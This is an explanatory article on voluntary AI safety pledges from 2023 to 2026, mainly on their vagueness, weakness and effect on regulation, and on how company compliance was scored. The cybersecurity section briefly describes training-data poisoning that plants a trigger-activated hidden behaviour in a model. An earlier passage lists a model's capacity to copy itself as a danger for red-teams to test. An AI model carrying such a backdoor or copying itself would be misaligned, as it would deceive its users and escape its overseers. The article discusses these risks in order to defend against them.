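# Voluntary AI safety commitments and the charge that they are vague, weak and a way to avoid regulation

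## What the pledges are and what critics say is wrong with them

Voluntary AI safety commitments are public promises by artificial intelligence (AI) companies to test, secure and report on their systems in ways that no law requires. Companies usually make them at a government's request. The practice began to spread in July 2023, when the Biden administration announced commitments from seven American companies, and by November 2026 many of the same companies had signed several more. Most of these pledges concern frontier models, which are general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time.

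Pledges differ from laws mainly in enforcement. Voluntary measures carry no penalties and often no monitoring, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* A company can decline to sign, sign and change nothing, or do part of what it promised in a way that outsiders can't check.

Pledges sometimes name a practice that has no agreed technical standard, which is a document that sets out how to measure something or what counts as doing it properly. Companies may follow a standard by choice or because a law requires it. The 2023 commitments included watermarking, which means marking AI-generated content so that software can recognise it. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) warns of "symbolic compliance" where companies promise watermarking without an enforceable standard or independent oversight.

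A contract gives a particular party the right to enforce it. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* contrasts the White House Accord of September 2026 with agreements the author's team negotiated with companies for CFIUS, the US government committee that screens foreign investment for security risks. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The Accord's signatories wrote that they "believe" each company "should" adopt certain controls. A government lawyer would strike both words from a CFIUS agreement, because nothing a company did could show such a statement to be false.

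Breaking a voluntary pledge can expose a company to claims under existing law. The Center for AI Safety's *Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient*, a newsletter article about the 2024 Seoul pledges, said that companies can violate such promises without serious repercussions. A reader with experience of voluntary schemes in other industries called that an oversimplification. A company that advertised a product on the strength of its safety practices and then dropped them could face a claim for deceptive advertising, and a listed company could face one for misleading its shareholders. In either case, the pledge would serve as evidence.

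### The main pledges, 2023 to 2026

- **July 2023:** Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI gave the White House eight commitments. Eight more companies signed in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024.
- **October 2023:** The G7 group of large economies released what OODA Loop described as a nonbinding code of conduct for AI developers.
- **November 2023:** Delegations from 28 countries pledged cooperation at the Bletchley Park summit in Britain, in a declaration that OpenAI also lists among its own voluntary commitments.
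- **May 2024:** Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit, promising to set limits on risk and keep within them.
- **2024:** The White House secured a separate set of commitments on image-based sexual abuse.
- **February 2025:** Around the Paris AI Action Summit several companies published or updated safety frameworks, their own documents on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do on finding them. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* noted that the meeting itself had turned from safety towards adoption.
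- **September 2026:** Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Business Standard's *US AI accord* summarised as four layers of oversight and "not a new AI law".
- **November 2026:** Ten companies and six governments signed the Paris Call for AI safety and security, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The developers' promises, as ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) listed them, include access for independent evaluators and a means of shutting systems down.

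Canada also has a voluntary code for generative AI. The European Commission says more than 230 organisations have made pledges under the EU's AI Pact ahead of the legal deadlines in the EU's AI Act.

### Three charges that often arrive together

One complaint is that the pledges require too little. A text that every signatory accepts can require no more than the least willing of them would accept, so it settles at the lowest common denominator. Chatham House uses that phrase for AI talks among states at the United Nations, but the reasoning also applies to companies. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, by Ee and O'Brien, identifies a gap in the July 2023 text that fits this complaint. Meta let anyone download and modify some of its most advanced models, while most of the other signatories were more reticent and sometimes cited the danger of misuse. The text barely addresses this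 difference. It says companies would release model weights (the numbers learned in training, with which anyone who copies them can run the model) "only when intended", but not how to decide. *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines*, on the education site DeepLearning.AI, added that the companies may already have been following most of what they signed. If so, the pledge changed little of what they did.

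Another complaint is that the wording lets each company read the same commitment differently and still claim to comply. Soon after the first White House pledge, an opinion piece in the Press Herald, a Maine newspaper, predicted that companies would "interpret and implement these commitments in dissimilar ways", and that a company under competitive pressure would choose the lax reading. Critics raised the same objection to the 2026 Accord. In Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, the law professor Kimberlee Weatherall complained that AI firms may define safety on their own terms, and the governance specialist Luiza Jarovsky said that nobody had defined "alignment" or "robust internal controls". Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, likewise faults an arrangement that lets developers set the scope of their own oversight. Wang and colleagues wanted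 to score companies against the eight commitments of 2023 but found no criteria for deciding whether a company had kept them, so they constructed their own 30 yes-or-no indicators.

Another charge is forestalling, the use of a pledge to make binding regulation less likely, later or weaker. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus, also quoted in Nautilus, paraphrased the Accord's opening bargain as "We agree not to be regulated." Csernatoni (2024), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, argued that the accumulation of summits, declarations and voluntary commitments often resembles "governance spectacle". After the 2025 Paris summit, a column in the Taipei Times (2025) argued that governments should already have turned the Bletchley and Seoul commitments into requirements. Some of the best evidence for the charge comes from supporters of the pledges. On the day of the July 2023 announcement,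 ITIF (2023), a Washington technology think tank, welcomed the commitments and urged the administration to encourage the European Union to follow its lead and avoid "heavy-handed regulations" such as the proposed AI Act. A single think tank's statement does not show that the companies signed to forestall regulation, let alone that they succeeded.

A pledge can be vague, weak or a way to avoid regulation without being all three. The core commitments of the EU's AI Pact are to adopt an AI governance strategy, map high-risk systems and promote AI literacy. They are modest, but it is possible to determine whether a company has a governance strategy, and the Pact prepares companies for a law that already exists. The Seoul text is nearly the opposite. ITPro quoted its signatories' promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below set thresholds. That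 is a very large promise, but the companies set the thresholds themselves.

A pledge's vagueness or weakness also doesn't determine how it affects legislation. The Accord is loosely worded, yet it says in its closing remarks that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". A strict, precise pledge that its signatories keep might do more than a weak one to persuade legislators that they don't need to act. The remedies also differ, since better drafting fixes vagueness but not weakness, and a pledge that is both strong and clear could still hinder legislation.

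### Six companies and one number

A precise pledge that every company will sign may have to be weak. Suppose a government wants six companies to sign the same pledge, and they would accept safety standards of at most 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 and 2 on a ten-point scale. A precise text that all six will sign can require only 2. If the government gives up the last company's signature, the requirement can rise to 4. Giving up a second signature raises it only to 5, and only one company would sign a text requiring 8. The government has to trade breadth (how many sign) against depth (how much they must do).

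Suppose the negotiators replace the number with a promise that each company will maintain "robust" safeguards. All six sign, and each acts at its own level, so average conduct is a little above 5. That looks far better than a precise text set at 2. But if the company at 8 slips to 3 when a rival gets ahead, it can point to the company at 2, which signed the same word and whose compliance nobody disputes. Outsiders therefore cannot hold any signatory to more than 2. Even 2 is not a firm minimum, because the company at that level could drift to 1 and call that robust as well.

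| Text | Signatories | What outsiders can demand |
|---|---|---|
| One number, all six must sign | 6 | 2 from each |
| One number, without the last company | 5 | 4 from each |
| One number, without the last two | 4 | 5 from each |
| "Robust" | 6 | No more than 2 from each |
| Each company publishes its own number | 6 | 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 and 2 |

The precise text at 2 does not lower any company's standard, since it sets only a minimum and the careful company may carry on at 8. The disadvantage of the word "robust" appears only in comparison with the text at 4, which would have let the government hold five companies to a definite standard. The government gave that up for a sixth signature, from a company whose conduct did not change.

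Whether that is a bad bargain depends partly on whether the sixth company is a small laggard, whose absence would matter little, or a frontier developer, whose absence would matter much more. *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (Gilligan, 2004) gives the example of the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, which came into force with only 29 states and the European Community, but those members accounted for 82 percent of world consumption of the chemicals. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign the Paris Call, and BetaKit thought it unclear how effective the commitments could be without them.

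The last row of the table comes from Gilligan's main result. He studied bargaining among states and showed that the trade-off between breadth and depth follows from assuming that all members must set their policies at an identical level. Without that assumption, the trade-off disappears for a broad class of problems. If each of the six companies can write down its own figure, all six sign, and outsiders can hold the most careful one to 8. The last company still promises only 2, but now everyone can see it. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, also think the usual dilemma is too simple, because the depth of an agreement has several dimensions, including specificity, which is where a pledge of 2 differs from a pledge to be "robust".

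The example also holds the six figures fixed. In practice, a company that expects a strict law may accept more than it otherwise would, or sign sooner in the hope of preventing it.

### The case for voluntary commitments

Defenders such as ITIF argue first that governments and companies can create and revise soft law much faster than legislatures can pass statutes. In the United States, the alternative may be no statute at all. Brandie Nonnecke, a technology policy researcher then at Berkeley, told Tech Brew (2023) that "the elephant in the room" was America's reliance on voluntary measures while Europe prepared comprehensive legislation. Within a week, Nonnecke (2023), in *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer*, defended the same commitments as perhaps the strongest steps available in a country where party politics so often blocks AI bills. The two positions are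 compatible. She also argued that a law compelling AI companies to open their models and data might violate their right to free speech, a point critics tend to overlook. A federal court had struck down a Maryland law on that ground for compelling online platforms to publish data about political advertisements. Voluntary disclosure doesn't raise this problem.

Defenders of flexible pledges argue that nobody yet knows enough to write good rules. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, notes that legislators would be regulating harms that researchers have not studied well, using safeguards that are still in their infancy. He cites the US National Environmental Policy Act as a warning, because its full reviews sometimes take more than four or five years and have stalled clean energy projects that an environmental law ought to favour. Under a pledge, companies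 can try different methods and drop the ones that fail. Wang and colleagues accept this advantage, but still recommend that each commitment specify its goal and what evidence would show that a company had met it. These positions are compatible, because uncertainty about the science is a good reason to leave the method open but a much weaker reason to leave the goal open.

Pledges also cross borders more easily than statutes, because developers in California, Toronto and Paris can make the same promise without waiting for a treaty or for legislatures to agree on definitions. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, published a safety framework alongside the American firms in early 2025. The pledges' reach is limited, though, and China was not among the countries the White House consulted in 2023, according to the Press Herald piece.

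The most ambitious claim is that the law can later adopt practices that companies have tried voluntarily. Wildeford cites aviation, where airlines adopted safety practices through their industry associations and federal regulators later built on them. Courts can draw on such practices before regulators do. In a negligence case, a judge asks what reasonable care required and often looks at what similar companies do, so a practice that began as a promise can become the standard for judging a company that never made that promise.

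Wildeford acknowledges that several things could break this sequence. AI may not have the decades that aviation had. A company can withdraw whenever it likes, as Google did in 2025 when it removed its commitment not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. Competition also rewards the companies that cut corners first. He concludes that voluntary commitments are a good start but will probably have to give way to binding rules, whereas ITIF defended them as a reason for Europe to hold back on regulation. The companies that signed in 2023 also appeared to expect binding rules, since they said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force.

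## The 2023 White House commitments and what companies did about them

In July 2023, seven companies signed the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, a three-page text containing eight commitments. Several of these pair an action that an outsider could check with an aim so general that almost any conduct would satisfy it.

### What the companies promised

In the first commitment, the companies promised that their own staff and independent experts would red-team "all major public releases of new models within scope", which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or do harm. They listed the dangers to look for, including help with biological and chemical weapons, hacking, control of physical systems, bias, and a model's capacity to copy itself, so an outsider could ask whether a company had tested a given model for self-copying. But the companies promised these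 dangers only "significant attention", with no minimum amount of testing and no standard for the results. The White House wrote in its preface that companies have a duty to make sure products are safe before releasing them, but the commitments include no promise to hold back a model that fails its tests.

Under the second commitment, the companies would "work toward" sharing information with one another and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. A company can work toward something for years without achieving it. The companies did firmly promise to establish or join a forum for developing shared safety standards. The forum "can facilitate" the exchange of information about new risks but does not have to, and companies would engage with governments and academics "as appropriate".

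The third commitment is to protect unreleased model weights. In the fourth, each company promised to offer bounties, contests or prizes to outsiders who report weaknesses in its AI systems, or to add those systems to an existing bug bounty, a scheme that pays people for finding security flaws. This commitment is easier to check than most because a company either runs such a scheme or doesn't, but it sets no minimum reward and gives researchers no protection against lawsuits.

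In the fifth commitment, the companies promised "robust" marking of AI-generated audio and images from systems they introduced "after the watermarking system is developed". They set no date for developing it, so a company that was slow to build a watermark could wait longer before having to mark anything. The commitment does not cover text, and it exempts content that people can easily recognise as artificial, such as the default voice of an AI assistant.

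The sixth commitment is to publish a report on every significant new model within scope. Each report should cover the company's safety evaluations, the model's limitations, its effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of red-teaming. This is probably the easiest of the eight commitments to check, because the report is evidence of whether the company complied. But companies need to publish their findings on dangerous capabilities only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose", and each company decides what is responsible. There is a good reason for this exception, since a detailed account of how a model helped with a weapon could help someone build one, but it could also let a company leave out an embarrassing result.

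In the seventh commitment, the companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", advancing safety research and privacy, and protecting children. Even a company with a two-person safety team could claim to meet the first of these. In the eighth, the companies promise to support frontier systems that help with problems such as climate change and cancer, to support training for students and workers, and to help citizens understand AI. Most companies that signed in July were already developing frontier systems.

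### The September text covered more models and added exceptions

The July commitments that mentioned particular models covered only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. These commitments therefore did not cover the chatbots and image generators already on the market. Companies could also keep releasing new models at or below the level of GPT-4 without red-teaming or reporting on them.

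When eight more companies signed in September, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* changed the test for which models were covered. A model was now covered if it was more powerful than the company's previous best. The July test would have required little from new signatories such as Adobe, IBM and Salesforce if they did not expect to overtake GPT-4. Suppose the best model on the market rates 100 on some capability scale and a company's own best rates 60. If the company releases a new model rated 75, the September test covers it but the July test does not.

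The September test can be looser than the July test. It compares a new model with what the company has "produced", whereas the July test compares it with what anyone has released. Suppose the best model on the market scores 100 and a leading company has an unreleased model that scores 120. If the company then releases a cheaper model that scores 110, the July wording would cover it, but the September wording, read literally, would not. The White House did not say in the September document whether the July signatories moved to the new test. It also never defined "overall more powerful", which leaves unclear how to judge a model that is better at programming but worse at something else.

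The September text also added exceptions. In July, the companies had promised to attend to the listed dangers for every major release in scope. In September, companies had to do so only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". This is sensible for a company whose image generator makes advertisements, since it has little reason to test whether the model can copy itself. But testing a more general model is partly meant to find out which dangers are relevant. The White House also added that red-teaming and information sharing should be consistent with "contractual obligations". A company that had agreed with a customer to keep a flaw confidential could therefore cite the contract as a reason not to share it.

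### Would the companies have done it anyway?

DeepLearning.AI suggested that the companies may already have been following most of the commitments they signed. This is a complaint about additionality, the part of a company's conduct that would not have happened without the pledge.

The commitments themselves lend some support to the charge that they are weak. The White House described red-teaming as "essential for building successful products" and unreleased model weights as "core intellectual property". Companies already had commercial reasons to test their products and guard their trade secrets. Some kinds of disclosure also help sales. Wang and colleagues found that all 16 signatories reported what their models could do, and attributed this to market forces.

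The White House called the pledges "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations" and wrote that AI would require new laws, oversight and enforcement. This addresses the fear that the pledges would take the place of a law, but not the doubt that they changed anything. President Biden then issued an executive order on AI in October 2023. A later administration rescinded it, but the voluntary commitments stayed in place.

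On the first anniversary of the commitments, the journalist Melissa Heikkilä asked the seven July signatories for MIT Technology Review what they had done. All but Inflection answered, mostly by listing their actions. According to Wang and colleagues, she found evidence of red-teaming, watermarking and investment in safety research, but less evidence of information sharing, rewards for outsiders who report flaws, and public reporting.

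Eight companies also published their own statements, some of which claimed too much. Meta counted its public documents about its models as information sharing, although the commitment on public reporting already covers them. Salesforce cited a bug bounty without specifying that it included AI systems. Anthropic published a page that matches each promise to particular actions. Wang and colleagues recommend this format to other companies, though they do not treat the page as proof that Anthropic kept its promises.

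Such lists can't show whether the commitments changed what a company did, because they leave out what it would have done otherwise. In July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI promised to establish or join an industry forum for AI safety, and that same month they founded one, the Frontier Model Forum. The dates don't show whether the talks with the White House prompted them to create it or they had already planned it and were happy to promise it.

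A promise to continue an existing practice can still be useful. It gives critics something to cite if the company stops, and it may lead slower companies to copy what the leaders already do. Any such copying should be easiest to see among the companies that signed in September, which had more catching up to do.

### Thirty indicators for eight promises

Wang and colleagues made their 30 indicators by splitting the eight commitments into short excerpts, two to seven per commitment. Scoring 16 companies on every indicator produced 480 judgements. Two researchers made each judgement independently, and the whole team discussed the cases where they disagreed.

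Many excerpts were too vague to judge as written, so the scorers wrote criteria for each. A company counted as having "empowered" its trust and safety team if it named such a team and documented the team's resources or authority. Only Google and Inflection met this criterion. OpenAI had formed a Safety and Security Committee, but the scorers found no relevant mention of a trust and safety team and gave it no point.

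The criteria for protecting children included a partnership with an organisation such as Thorn, which works against child sexual abuse. Meta passed because of its partnerships, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents child sexual exploitation from being detected. To pass on helping citizens understand AI, a company needed a lasting initiative that covered the technology's nature, capabilities, limitations and impact, and no company passed. Microsoft and OpenAI had launched a $2 million fund for AI education, but the scorers rejected it as evidence for OpenAI because the fund's description mentioned only AI's capabilities.

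Each of these decisions is defensible, but some are stricter than others. Another team could have failed Meta on children and passed OpenAI on public education without contradicting the White House text. The two scorers initially disagreed on 117 of the 480 judgements, almost a quarter, and Wang and colleagues call the commitments' ambiguous wording a core source of disagreement. The scorers were researchers working together on one set of criteria, so companies that each apply their own, and benefit from a lenient answer, have much more room to differ. This is good evidence for the charge that signatories can read the same commitment in different ways and all claim to comply.

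The scorers used only each company's own publications up to 31 December 2024, excluding leaks, news reports and outside tests. A zero therefore means that they found no adequate public evidence, which does not prove that the company broke its promise. A point is not proof of compliance either, because it usually rests on the company's description of its own conduct. The scores do not cover what companies did in 2025 or 2026.

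How much a zero counts against a company depends on the commitment. A company may be prudent to say nothing about how it protects model weights, since a description of the defences could help an attacker. Saying nothing about a bug bounty is more damaging, because outsiders won't send reports to a scheme they have never heard of. The public reporting commitment was itself a promise to publish. Under the first commitment, companies also promised to disclose their "red-teaming and safety procedures" in the same reports, although Wang and colleagues treat public reporting as the only commitment that obliged companies to publish anything. Discretion is therefore a poor excuse for a zero on red-teaming, at least for a company that had released a model within scope.

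### What the scores show

The average company met about 53 percent of the indicators. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, or 25 of the 30, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 percent, or four indicators, but it had signed only about five months before the cut-off date. Results varied even more between commitments than between companies.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score | Companies at zero |
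|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% | 6 |
| Information sharing | 4 | 50% | 0 |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% | 11 |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 2 | 34% | 8 |
| Watermarking and provenance | 4 | 92% | 1 |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% | 0 |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% | 0 |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | 5 |

The high score for watermarking is partly due to the scoring method. Half of the companies received full marks automatically because their main models do not produce images or audio. The other eight averaged about 84 percent, which is still the best result for any commitment. Many of them follow an existing industry standard for recording where content came from, but Apple scored zero. Without the automatic points, the average across all the commitments falls by about three percentage points.

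How well companies did on information sharing depended heavily on the wording of the promise. All 16 met the indicator for joining a forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, and membership alone was enough. Only OpenAI and Anthropic gave public evidence of meeting the more demanding indicator for sharing information with the government. Both had signed agreements that gave the Institute access to their models for testing.

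Companies scored worst on securing model weights, at 17 percent. The 16 companies were each judged on three indicators, and together they met eight out of a possible 48. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft met two each, Google and Amazon met one each, and the other eleven met none. Nvidia, one of the eleven, offers clients services for this kind of protection but did not clearly disclose that it protects its own models in the same way.

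The published version of the paper also contains a figure of 23 percent for weight security. The difference is due to Palantir, which gets credit for all three indicators by default in the detailed tables because it is not a frontier developer. This raises the total to 11 of 48 and leaves ten companies at zero. The lower figure is the better measure of conduct because Palantir's three points do not reflect any security practice.

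The overall scores also don't rank the companies by safety, because every indicator counts equally. A published list of prohibited uses adds as much to a score as a programme for detecting employees who might steal a model. Anthropic scored zero on the three indicators for society's greatest challenges, which count for as much in its total as the three on weight security.

The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, and those that signed in September averaged 45. Wang and colleagues doubt that the extra two months explain the gap, since both groups had at least 15 months before the cut-off. They suspect that the July companies' business practices fitted the commitments better. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 percent, and the other companies averaged 41. The two comparisons largely overlap, because the six Forum members are all the July signatories except Inflection,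 which scored 37 percent, below the September average. One company is weak evidence, but Inflection's result suggests that signing early did little by itself to raise a company's score.

The study cannot show whether the pledge changed what companies did, because it has no scores from before they signed. Its search for evidence began at the start of 2023, about half a year before the first signatures, so a company could earn a point for something it had started before the pledge existed. High scores among the July companies are therefore weak evidence that the commitments worked. The September scores are more informative, because those companies still showed public evidence for fewer than half of the indicators after 15 months, even with some points awarded automatically. They may have done more in private, but a large effect on their conduct would probably have produced more public evidence.

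### Recommendations for later pledges

Wang and colleagues recommend that governments tailor commitments to different companies, as well as word them more precisely. The 2023 signatories all made essentially the same promises, including to secure model weights, although some developed frontier models and others mainly built products with AI. Governments could instead write commitments for a particular company, or for one layer of the industry, and specify which companies belong to that layer.

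In the White House's 2024 commitments on image-based sexual abuse, Meta and Microsoft accepted different duties because they run different platforms. Wang and colleagues say those commitments adopted some of their recommendations. Separate duties also mean that one company's reluctance no longer limits what another can promise.

They finally recommend that pledges let the public verify what companies do. A company might, for example, publish a report six months after signing that sets out what it did for each commitment and whether it acted differently because of the pledge. But the company would have an obvious interest in crediting its good conduct to the pledge. A record, made at signing, of what the company already did would be harder to dispute. In 2023, the White House could have asked each company which of the listed practices it already followed and published the answers with the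 commitments.

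## What a promise of strict cybersecurity commits a company to

Suppose a company promises "strict cybersecurity" for its training data, the text, images and other material from which a model learns. It could claim to keep that promise with either a list of authorised users or an isolated network built to keep out spies. This wording is hypothetical and does not appear in the White House commitments of 2023, the G7's code of conduct or the Seoul commitments, but the White House commitments drew similar complaints. Press Herald's *Take no comfort in Big Tech's commitment to responsible AI* (2023) predicted that companies would interpret them differently. In Computerworld's *White House promises on AI regulation called 'vague' and 'disappointing'*, the Gartner analyst Avivah Litan called them "relatively vague".

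### What the pledges ask companies to protect

The White House text covers "proprietary and unreleased model weights" and does not mention securing training data. Companies promised to limit access to employees whose jobs require it, to run a "robust" programme for detecting insider threats, and to keep the weights in an "appropriately secure environment". The access rule is fairly precise, because an auditor could check whether each person with access to the weights needs it for their job.

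The insider-threat programme must be "consistent with protections provided for their most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets", so the standard depends on how each company already protects its secrets. A chip designer that screens its engineers and logs every download would have to do the same for its model weights. A young company that guards nothing carefully could guard its weights just as loosely and still meet the standard.

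The G7 governments came closer to the critics' phrase. Their *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* asks developers for "robust security controls" and says these "may include" securing weights, algorithms, servers and datasets, so a developer could leave its datasets out of these controls without contradicting the code. The code is firmer about weights, which it says developers should keep in a secure environment with limited access. It also asks developers to review their security regularly and keep it "to a high standard", but doesn't define that standard. A separate part of the code, on personal data, addresses the different risk that a finished model will reveal confidential material in its answers.

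In Seoul in 2024, companies repeated the White House wording almost exactly, promising to invest in cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards for proprietary and unreleased weights. They also agreed to explain how they would keep risks within their limits, giving "robust security controls for unreleased model weights" as an example of a suitable measure. Like the White House wording, neither promise mentions training data.

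The emphasis on weights makes sense because a thief who copies them avoids paying for the training, while one who copies the training data does not. Ee and O'Brien noted that the head of the US National Security Agency and the country's cyberspace ambassador had both warned that adversaries such as China might try to steal leading companies' models. Anne Neuberger, a White House adviser, said that the government had already briefed the companies on cybersecurity. Yet the companies did not promise to withstand attacks by a foreign state, and the only attackers the commitment specifically mentions are insiders.

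Training data also needs protection because someone who can alter it may be able to teach the model a hidden behaviour, such as writing insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears. This attacker doesn't need to steal anything, so defences against theft may miss the attack.

### Five questions for a security promise

An outsider trying to find out whether a company had kept a security promise would need answers to these questions:

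- Which asset does the promise cover, and does it cover theft, tampering or both?
- Which attacker should the defences be able to stop?
- Which controls will the company use?
- By when will they be in place?
- Who will check, and who will learn the result?

A promise of "strict cybersecurity of training data" only partly identifies the asset to be protected, and it doesn't specify controls, attackers, a deadline or who will check the work. The White House commitment identifies the asset, describes some controls and mentions one kind of attacker, but it sets no deadline for any control and names no one to check the work. These omissions probably contributed to the signatories' score of only 17 percent on weight security. Wang and colleagues questioned whether such high-level commitments are meaningful, because their wording is vague and a company's practices are hard to judge as a whole.

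Even an easily observed security practice may not cover a company's models. The White House signatories promised to reward outsiders who report flaws, but OpenAI's bug bounty excluded problems with its models, according to Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who tracks AI companies' safety practices, told the publication that most companies were technically meeting most commitments but often implementing them weakly.

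A pledge doesn't have to answer every question in detail. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* reports that the European Central Bank gave the largest eurozone banks until 31 October 2026 to show how they would defend themselves against AI-driven attacks. That demand specifies the type of attack, the deadline and who will check the banks' answers, but lets each bank propose its own controls. The central bank can demand this because it supervises those banks, but companies could write a voluntary pledge in the same form.

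### A scale for the attacker

The question about the attacker affects the cost more than the other four do. A company needs very different defences against an intelligence service than against an amateur hacker. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, defines five security levels by the strongest kind of attacker that a system would probably stop.

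| Level | Attacker the system would probably stop | Approximate budget for one attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | $10,000 |
| 3 | Leading criminal groups, corporate spies and insiders | $1 million |
| 4 | State intelligence agencies in their ordinary operations | $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states, when the theft is a top priority | $1 billion |

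At level 1, a company can stop a hobbyist who tries well-known tools for a few days. At level 2, it can stop a skilled professional who spends a few weeks on the attack but will move on if there is an easier target. Level 2 would be enough for many ordinary businesses.

Level 3 is a much bigger step, because the attackers are targeting this particular company and may have help from inside. An employee with a grudge already has a badge and a password, so defences against outsiders do little to stop them. The company has to reduce the number of people who can access the weights, keep the copies in a few closely monitored places, and make it difficult for even authorised people to remove them.

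At level 4, the opponent is a state agency with about a hundred specialists and a year to work. It may exploit flaws that no software maker has discovered, or recruit an employee. At level 5, a leading state assigns perhaps a thousand people to the job for years. The RAND team judged that AI companies could not yet reach this level and would probably need help from national security agencies. For the upper end of the scale, it suggested measures including completely isolated networks and physical limits on how fast data can leave a building. Such limits suit weights well because the files are so large that leaking them over a slow connection would take a very long time.

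The scale was made for the theft of weights, but it can be applied to training data because its levels describe attackers, who are the same people whatever they want to steal. The controls are harder to apply to training data, because many engineers need to read and clean the data every day, and parts of it may come from public websites, where someone can tamper with it before the company collects it.

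### Three companies that all say "strict"

Imagine three companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar. Each has signed a pledge to maintain strict cybersecurity for its training data.

Only 40 of Alder's 900 employees can open the data store, and a manager approves each of them. Alder calls this strict compared with its old arrangement, which let any employee browse the data. But a criminal who tricks one of those 40 people into revealing a password still gets access to all the data.

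Birch has a certificate under ISO/IEC 27001, a widely used standard for managing information security. An outside auditor has confirmed that Birch lists its risks, chooses controls, assigns responsibility for them and reviews them. The certificate is useful, but Birch decided which parts of the business it covers and which remaining risks to accept, and the auditor did not try to break in. If the certificate covers the customer database but not the training cluster, it is no evidence that the training data is secure.

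Cedar is preparing for an attack by a foreign intelligence service. It keeps the data on a network with no connection to the internet, requires two people to approve every export, checks the data for unexplained changes and pays specialists to attack its systems as a state agency might. Its researchers complain that simple tasks take days.

| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset | The main data store | Whatever the certificate covers | All copies of the data |
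| Attacker | Not specified | Not specified | A state intelligence service |
| Controls | A list of 40 users | Controls that Birch selected | Isolation, dual approval, integrity checks |
| Deadline | None | Renewal of the certificate | Before the next training run |
| Checker | A manager | An outside auditor | Hired attackers |
| RAND level | Perhaps 1 | Perhaps 2 | Aims at 4 |

The levels for Alder and Birch are guesses. Neither a user list nor a certificate shows which attackers a company can stop, so Birch's security might be excellent.

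Suppose a criminal group spends $1 million and several months on each company and bribes a data engineer there. At Alder, the engineer is on the list and copies the data in an afternoon. At Birch, the outcome depends on whether the company chose to monitor large downloads. At Cedar, the engineer needs a second person's approval, so the group has to bribe someone else or find another way in. Alder can still say afterwards that its security was strict and that no company is immune to a determined criminal, and nothing in the pledge contradicts this.

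A better text might read: "By 30 June, every copy of the training data for our most capable model will be on systems that would probably stop a leading criminal group with one employee's help. An outside firm will test this each year, and we will publish whether we passed." This text specifies no controls, but Alder could not sign it honestly without spending a good deal of money. Birch would have to find out whether it could, and Cedar could sign at once.

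Certificates like Birch's do appear in companies' accounts of their promises. In correspondence published by the Brennan Center (2025), a legal policy institute in New York, Amazon said that its cloud business had received ISO/IEC 42001 certification for its AI services, "demonstrating our commitment to AI risk management", and then mentioned the voluntary commitments it had joined. The standard covers policies, risk management, accountability and monitoring, according to the *Toolkit for small- and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) deploying artificial intelligence (AI)* from ISED, Canada's industry ministry. The certificate is reasonable evidence that Amazon manages AI risks systematically, but it does not show which attackers Amazon could keep away from its weights or data.

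### What five developers promised in their own frameworks

Companies can be more specific in their own safety frameworks than in a joint pledge, because they don't need competitors to agree to the wording. The frameworks share many elements, but METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, notes in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that some differ substantially. The table records what five developers promised in 2025. Companies often rewrite these documents, and Anthropic has since replaced its policy altogether, so some of the promises are no longer in force.

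| Company and date | What it promised about theft | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Protection from most non-state attackers once a model needs its "ASL-3" safeguards | More capable insiders, and states that target the company |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A list of controls for models with "High" capability, including outside security audits | Which grade of attacker the controls must stop |
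| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | RAND levels 2 to 4, depending on the dangerous capability | The levels are recommendations |
| Meta, February 2025 | Restricted access and protection against hacking for high-risk models | How strong the protection must be |
| xAI, August 2025 | Security sufficient to stop a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical model information | Which controls, and who checks them |

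Google DeepMind used the RAND scale most directly, recommending level 2 for a model that could help significantly with weapons of mass destruction and level 4 for one that could automate AI research. Readers can look up what those levels mean, but a recommendation binds the company less than a promise would. Google DeepMind has also argued that such security brings its full benefit only if other developers adopt it too.

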